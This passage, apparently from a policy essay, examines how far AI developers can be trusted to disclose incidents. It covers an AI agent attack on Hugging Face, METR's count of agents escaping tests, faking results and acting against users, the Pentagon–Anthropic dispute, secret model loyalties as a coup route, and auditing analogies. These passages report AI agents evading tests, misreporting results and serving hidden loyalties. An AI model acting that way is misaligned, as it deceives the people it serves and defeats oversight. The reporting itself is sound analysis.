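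OpenAI's report also had gaps, and it was less technical than the account that Hugging Face, the victim, had published four weeks earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report left out the exact instructions that OpenAI had given the agents, and that OpenAI did not answer her question about this. Outsiders would want to know whether anything in those instructions encouraged the agents to break the rules.

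METR has since asked developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' wishes.

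### Official inquiries

Governments can demand documents that METR could only request. Australia's government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Albanese told reporters that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents under AI legislation planned for 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation itself only asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) pointed out.

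The Australian government criticised OpenAI for disclosing the breach badly, but it published only the recommendations and not the findings behind them, so Australians still have no full official account of the breach. There is also no criminal investigation. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime.

In what may have been the most useful evidence Australia's parliament heard, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in October that notifying anyone of such a breach was at their own discretion. Both said they would welcome a law requiring it. Their record so far therefore shows how they behave when they think notification is optional.

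*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in September, with a deadline of 1 October, and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. Democrats also sent questions. At the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in a statement that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026).

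The FTC began its investigation in the summer and issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) observe in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027.

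Subpoenas matter here because they can be used to obtain internal messages. In the Boeing and tobacco cases, the companies' own documents proved the concealment that others had suspected. OpenAI's internal messages between 12 August and 10 September might do the same, or they might clear the company by showing nothing worse than a queue of cases waiting for review.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

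In one earlier episode, a developer's intention is clearer because it was in writing. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

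Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back such shares. He was responsible for these documents, which had been in force for some time. His signature does not prove that he had read them closely, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare.

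Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises. It said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

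A company may want such agreements for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity from people who leave on bad terms, but the agreements still suppress warnings. Suppose five people leave a company knowing about a serious danger, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of speaking out. The chance that the public hears from at least one of them is 83 per cent. If the threat of losing their savings cuts each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance that the public hears from anyone falls to 23 per cent.

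Dyck and colleagues found that employees are among the people most likely to expose financial fraud, so these agreements put pressure on one of the better sources of information. Few former employees criticised OpenAI's safety work before 2024. Some may have had nothing to criticise, but others were not free to speak because of the agreements. Legislators have since begun to protect people who report dangers at AI companies.

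### Scoring promises

The incidents involve a few developers on a few occasions, but researchers have also tried to measure more broadly whether AI companies keep their promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

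*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme based on those commitments to grade sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

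A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise to protect its weights. The company may still have protected them. Security teams have good reasons not to publish everything they do, so public evidence may be less informative about this commitment than about any other. But a promise that outsiders can't check isn't much use to anyone except the company, which could describe its general approach, or let an auditor confirm it, without helping thieves.

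The method can also overrate companies that publish a lot. OpenAI scored high but was slow to notify Australia. A company can publish long documents about its models and still be slow to report a particular failure. The scores are better evidence of how much companies publish than of how they behave when publishing would hurt them.

Later measures are no more encouraging. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university-led project that scores developers on how much they reveal about their models, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so the fall may not be entirely due to companies disclosing less. At the end of 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, graded leading developers on their safety practices, and none got above a C+. Those grades depend more on the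 reviewers' judgement than the other two measures do.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A company can also change its promise publicly. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Many people took this as the clearest sign that Anthropic would put safety ahead of commercial advantage. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

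Anthropic said its main reason was that stopping alone, while less careful developers carried on, could leave the world less safe. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to report regularly on the risks of its models and publish plans for reducing them.

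Anthropic announced and explained the change, so none of this was concealment. Outsiders may also learn more from the new reports than they did from the old policy. The competitive argument is reasonable too, and resembles the Foresight Institute's objection to a ban on nanotechnology.

The new policy weakens the pledge where it would have mattered most. A company loses little by pausing when its rivals are far behind and a great deal when they are close, so a promise to pause is mainly useful as a commitment to accept the larger loss. The new policy keeps the promise only for when rivals are far behind. Anyone who had classed Anthropic as a responsible developer partly because of the pledge had to reconsider in February, and could do so only because the company was open about the change. A regime that classes companies as responsible based on their promises will have to check whether those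 promises are still in place.

### What can outsiders infer from self-reports?

The record partly supports the idea that safety-minded firms are more candid. OpenAI published a long account of its own failure and let METR in without a court order, and Anthropic chose to disclose its three break-ins. Such reports are fairly believable, because a company has little reason to invent stories that make it look careless. Volkswagen, by contrast, gave regulators false explanations for more than a year.

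However, a company can report only what it has found. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack for a week and the Medicare breach for nearly eight weeks, and no amount of honesty would have shortened either delay. The number of incidents that outsiders hear about depends on three things:

incidents reported = incidents that happened × share the company finds × share of those it reports

A company that reports four incidents may have had five, found four and reported them all. Another that reports four may have had 40, found 20 and reported only four. The two would look identical from outside, although the first is careful and honest and the second is neither. Ranking developers by their reported incidents could even penalize the best ones, since a company that searches billions of records will find more incidents than one that doesn't search.

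Silence is therefore hard to interpret. A developer that has disclosed no break-ins may have better barriers or worse monitoring, or it may know of incidents it has told nobody about. We can't tell from the 2026 cases how common that is, just as we couldn't from the exposed government secrets.

These cases may also be a poor guide to failures that stay inside a company. Hugging Face could notice an intruder in its own systems, and Services Australia could at least confirm the flaw once somebody pointed it out. But nobody outside a developer can notice if a model sabotages the developer's safety research, or if an employee misuses a model that the public doesn't know exists. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before any public release, with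 little outside scrutiny. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time, outsiders depend entirely on the developer to tell them if something has gone wrong.

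## Who decides who is trusted?

Any regime that sorts actors needs someone to assign the labels. AI companies label the customers of their cybersecurity programmes, but a government can also label the companies, as the US government did in 2026. A company that needs a good label has a reason to please whoever grants it, even in matters unrelated to safety.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross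 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, a law that lets an agency collect scattered records may do little harm while the agency has too few analysts to combine them, but much more once a model can combine them.

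On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

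Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, under two laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, wrote the memo justifying the label and called the company hostile in it. Two days after the date on that memo, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "I think we are very close here".

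### Why the Pentagon objected

Armed forces need equipment they can rely on. If a supplier reserves the right to forbid some lawful operations, commanders can't plan to use its product for them. Hegseth also objected on democratic grounds. Voters choose the president, who commands the military, and Congress sets the legal limits, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. He accused them of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

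Michael gave two examples of what he feared. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming missile would have no time for that call. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record weakens both examples. The phone call was part of an offer to make the limits more flexible, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

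The government's better argument was that models are hard to inspect. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that Justice Department lawyers told the court AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could train its moral judgements into a model before delivery without disclosing it. The model might then refuse an order, or carry it out badly, in circumstances that no tester had thought to try.

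The danger might also grow with later versions of Claude. In May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned appeal judges of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Judge Gregory Katsas added that the military would soon need a model totally different from its current one, so assurances about the current Claude would not cover that model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, made a similar case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a supplier it depends on.

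All of this could be true even if Anthropic is honest. A company that sincerely believes a use is wrong may even be a less dependable supplier for that use than a company with no principles.

### Why Anthropic said the label was false

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model once the military was using it. It could not see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Updating Claude meant replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test the new version before using it. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic had a secret way in, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

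Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeal judges that a government can decline to buy a model it distrusts. By designating Anthropic a security threat, the Pentagon also damaged the company's reputation with other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

These replies deal well with the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle, but less well with the fear of hidden restrictions in a future model. Tests before delivery can miss things, as official emissions tests did for years with Volkswagen's cars. However, the Pentagon can't see inside its other suppliers' models either, and their staff may also have moral or commercial reasons to limit what a model will do. The difficulty of inspection is a reason to test every supplier's models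 harder, not to single out the company that stated its limits openly.

### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

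Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

Lin inferred the government's motive largely from timing and officials' own words. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the military praised Claude and gave the company high clearances. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth then attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael wrote that the risk had increased as the company grew more hostile in the press. The government argued that it would have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk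 for refusing its terms even if the company had made no public statements. Lin was not persuaded, partly because officials kept negotiating with the company and later discussed how to use its new model, Mythos. She concluded that they had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) quotes her as saying that the risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled". Whoever assigns a label can correct simple mistakes by first hearing from the party concerned. The third ground was that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the law he used, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that openly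 negotiating contract terms did not make Anthropic an adversary. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

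| | Designation before Judge Lin | Designation before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does a good motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other designation, and the wording of the laws explains much of the difference between the two rulings. But the majority also rejected Anthropic's claims of retaliation and unfair procedure, which Lin had upheld based on much the same events.

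Like security engineers, the majority asked what a supplier's failure could do to the military, regardless of whether the supplier meant well. An engineer would apply that test to every supplier. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could probably designate most of them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A broader definition gives the Pentagon more discretion over which suppliers to label.

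The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

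Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies can still use it. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record. According to the same report, the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

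### Approving the users

In June 2026 the government shifted its attention from the companies that supply AI to the people who use it. It issued a directive against foreign nationals' use of two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved customers.

There are sensible reasons to consider nationality. A foreign intelligence service can pressure its own citizens through their families, and a government can more easily prosecute people who live under its laws. Citizenship is also easier to check than intentions. But it is a weak guide to how a particular person will behave. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI, was an American, and so was Bruce Ivins, whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters. A general ban on foreign users would also shut out allies such as Poland's national response team, which used OpenAI's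 models to find flaws in router software.

When a government also approves individual customers, it gains influence over the company that wants to sell to them. A developer that needs officials' permission to sell may hesitate to criticise those officials. The Anthropic case suggests this worry is realistic. Several trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

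### A treaty that sorts states by date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also gives some states rights that it denies to others. It defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met this test: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons binds only the other members. In return, all members promise to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith, and those without weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

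The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states, 1 January 1967, does not measure responsibility. China qualified because it had tested a bomb in October 1964. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe how American officials had considered attacking China's nuclear plants before that test. A few years later the treaty placed China in the same class as the United States. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, so it stayed out.

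One advantage of a fixed date over a judgement about character is that nobody can change it to reward a friend or punish a critic. Britain's status under the treaty rests on a bomb test in 1952, which no president can undo, whereas Hegseth could decide in the middle of a negotiation that Anthropic had become a risk. Governments have still shown favouritism in the rules around the treaty. In 2008, at American urging, the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their export rules. This let India buy civilian nuclear fuel and equipment while keeping its weapons, even though the suppliers had first organised in response to its 1974 nuclear test.

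### Are some nuclear states more responsible?

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied American weapons scientists, argued that the West distinguishes responsible from dangerous nuclear states mostly by assumption. He published *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and many Western commentators reacted with alarm. He examined four reasons people gave for considering poorer countries' weapons especially dangerous: that these countries could not afford the weapons, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lacked the technical skill to keep the weapons safe, and that their leaders were too irrational or their governments too weak.

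Gusterson applied each reason to the established nuclear powers. The United States also spent heavily on weapons while many of its citizens were poor. The superpowers went through crises in which leaders might have had only minutes to decide, and American forces had serious accidents with nuclear weapons. The United States was also the only country to have used them in war. He argued that people who think a fault disqualifies Pakistan should explain why it doesn't disqualify the United States. He thought many of them avoided the question because they took Western rationality for granted.

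This is a good test for any label, and the one applied to Anthropic fails it. The government conceded that Claude was no more opaque than its rivals' models, yet cited opacity as a reason to fear Anthropic in particular. Some nuclear states may still be safer than others, despite Gusterson's comparison. Two countries can have the same kinds of fault to very different degrees, and a state whose army often overthrows its government may be more likely to lose control of a weapon. But the comparison does mean that anyone who claims such a difference has to prove it.

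Defenders of the treaty can reply that it has worked even though it is unequal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The treaty is only part of the reason most states don't have nuclear weapons. Many never wanted the bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure. States with no plans to build a bomb are also more willing to promise not to. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and they still found that the treaty had helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

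Another argument for keeping the group small doesn't depend on its members being more responsible. Suppose every nuclear state has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of using a weapon by mistake, independently of the others. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one does so is 36 per cent with nine such states and 71 per cent with 25. On these assumptions, the risk depends only on how many states have the weapons, not on which ones. The same reasoning counts against the existing arsenals, because nine states still create a large risk, and it supports the promise to disarm that the nuclear powers have not kept.

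### When exclusive access becomes the danger

A small group with sole access to a powerful technology may be able to use it against everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize control of a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and enough of them could stop a coup by refusing. AI systems that could do their work would remove that protection.

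Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Somebody could build secret loyalties into a model, so that it seemed to serve its users while serving one person. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Heads of state and leaders of AI companies could use these routes. Vetting outsiders would offer little protection, because the people who could do the most harm would already have access.

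Their argument applies to the Pentagon dispute because surveillance and the use of force are two areas where a would-be dictator has always needed many people to cooperate. A company that refuses to automate them preserves a check on the government, whatever the company's motives. But Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives also has merit, because a company that could secretly control how the military's AI behaves would have the kind of hidden power that Davidson and colleagues fear.

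One proposal is to give several independent parties access to the most powerful systems, so that none of them gets far ahead. The danger is that wider access also gives more people the means to attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. Civilisation might not survive if everyone could do this, because among millions of people a few would want to destroy a city.

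How widely to share access therefore depends on what the AI can do. If one user could release a deadly pathogen, every additional user adds to the danger, and other people's access to the same model may not protect anyone in time. Wider access is safer for abilities like planning or finding software flaws, because a group gains the most from these when its opponents lack them, and opponents with similar tools can defend themselves. Many models, however, will have both kinds of ability.

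Both mistakes can be hard to undo. A developer can't retrieve a model it has published, and citizens may not be able to remove a group that has used exclusive access to take power. Giving a few independent parties access avoids both extremes, but somebody still has to choose them. If a president or a company's chief executive makes that choice alone, the parties may not actually be independent.

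## Which checks work when a party may be hiding something?

Some trusted parties will turn out to be hiding something, no matter who decides which parties to trust. A safety regime therefore needs ways to verify a party's claims without relying on its word. Regimes usually send in an auditor or inspector, but that person may also have reasons to hide the truth. Economists tested a way around this problem at polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

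### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court added private audits because it was unhappy with how well government inspections were controlling pollution. An auditor visited each of the more polluting plants for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution from its chimneys and drains, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

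The court had tried to prevent cheating. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while proper measurements at a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors presumably invented some of their readings. An honest auditor would have charged more for a less favorable report, and few plants would have wanted that. The regulator barely looked at the reports because it did not believe them.

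In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

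The other plants kept the old rules. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at some of those plants too, so the researchers could compare reports with real pollution in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of chimney dust just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of chimney dust just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
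| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as meeting the dust limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures that were low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the dust readings show that some auditors still made up numbers.

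Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over the whole experiment, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The same firm was more honest at some plants than at others, a difference that a regulator would have missed by sorting firms into honest and dishonest ones.

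The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old-rules group, and the difference shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also very high. Even so, the experiment gives much stronger evidence about honesty than about how much pollution fell.

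### Four changes in one package

The researchers tested random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy together because they had too few plants to test each separately. So the experiment can't show how much any one of them would achieve alone.

Repeating some measurements, paying auditors more and assigning them at random would each probably achieve little on its own. If a plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone occasionally repeats the measurements. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old prices still couldn't afford to take the measurements.

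The researchers did find a hint that pay for accuracy, which started a year after the other changes, had an effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But this compares one year with the next, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

Gujarat then adopted part of the design. 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. The new guidelines required random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

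National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment. But an auditor's duties under these rules include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. If companies end up choosing or paying their auditors, the national system could have much the same weakness as Gujarat's old one. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could also undermine the auditors' credibility.

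### A promise to be responsible

American chemical companies tried to do without outside checkers. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

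King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the programme's codes contained over 100 management practices, none of which set a limit on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress every year. The chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to verify it. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for that reason.

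To see whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. They covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others in the same industry, adjusting for size.

Members polluted more than comparable companies. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The evidence gives no sign that the programme helped its members improve, though it doesn't establish that it held them back.

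A lack of sanctions may explain both results. If an association can't keep out bad performers, they may join to hide among better ones, which economists call adverse selection. If nobody checks members' efforts, they may adopt the code but skip the expensive parts, which is a form of moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, because a company shares in the industry's better reputation even if it does none of the work. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified similar collective action problems in Responsible Care.

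King and Lenox acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The companies reported their own emissions, so more careful members might have looked dirtier only because they left less out. The data also don't cover everything in the codes, such as emergency planning. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. The programme may have contributed to their improvement by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined, and comparing members with non-members would make that benefit look like a failure.

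Industry self-regulation can be more effective when a government agency backs it. The American nuclear power industry's own safety institute twice showed its assessments of a plant to the federal regulator, which could then carry out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Companies in Responsible Care must now have third-party audits to confirm that they follow the programme's requirements, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. This is better than self-assessment, but Gujarat's factories also had third-party audits, so much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

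### People who come across the truth

An auditor spends only a few days a year at a company whose employees are there all the time. Dyck and colleagues studied who exposed the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In an early version of the study, they credited employees with 19 per cent of cases, industry regulators with 16 per cent, and the media with 14 per cent. No single type of actor exposed more than 20 per cent. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35 per cent of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

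These shares cover only detected frauds. Employees might know about many more and stay silent, with good reason. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that auditors and analysts gain little from exposing a fraud and that employees seem to lose by it. Journalists gain from exposing large cases because a big story helps a career, but a small or technical danger may not interest them.

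Employees can also gain from reporting a company that has cheated the government. Under American law, someone with evidence of such a fraud can bring a "qui tam" suit on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards led to more detection without more frivolous suits, and suggested extending them to corporate fraud generally. In 2010 Congress created rewards for information about securities fraud, worth between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected in larger cases.

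Rewards of this kind are harder to arrange for safety because a hidden danger, unlike a fraud, may not have cost anyone money yet. A regulator could instead pay rewards out of fines for concealment, but only if the law makes concealing the danger an offence.

Several groups that might expose a secret are a useful check even if each is unreliable. If five groups each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing it, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one did. Silencing one group would reduce that only to 59 per cent. In practice the groups are not independent. Journalists and regulators often get their information from employees, so a company that frightens its staff can block several groups at once.

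### What nuclear inspectors may look at

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA's nuclear inspectors worked much like accountants. A state declared its nuclear material and the places that held it. Inspectors visited those places, weighed and measured the material, and installed seals and cameras. They wanted to detect in good time when enough material for one bomb went missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for an undeclared site. Iraq exploited this by building its secret programme alongside the declared one.

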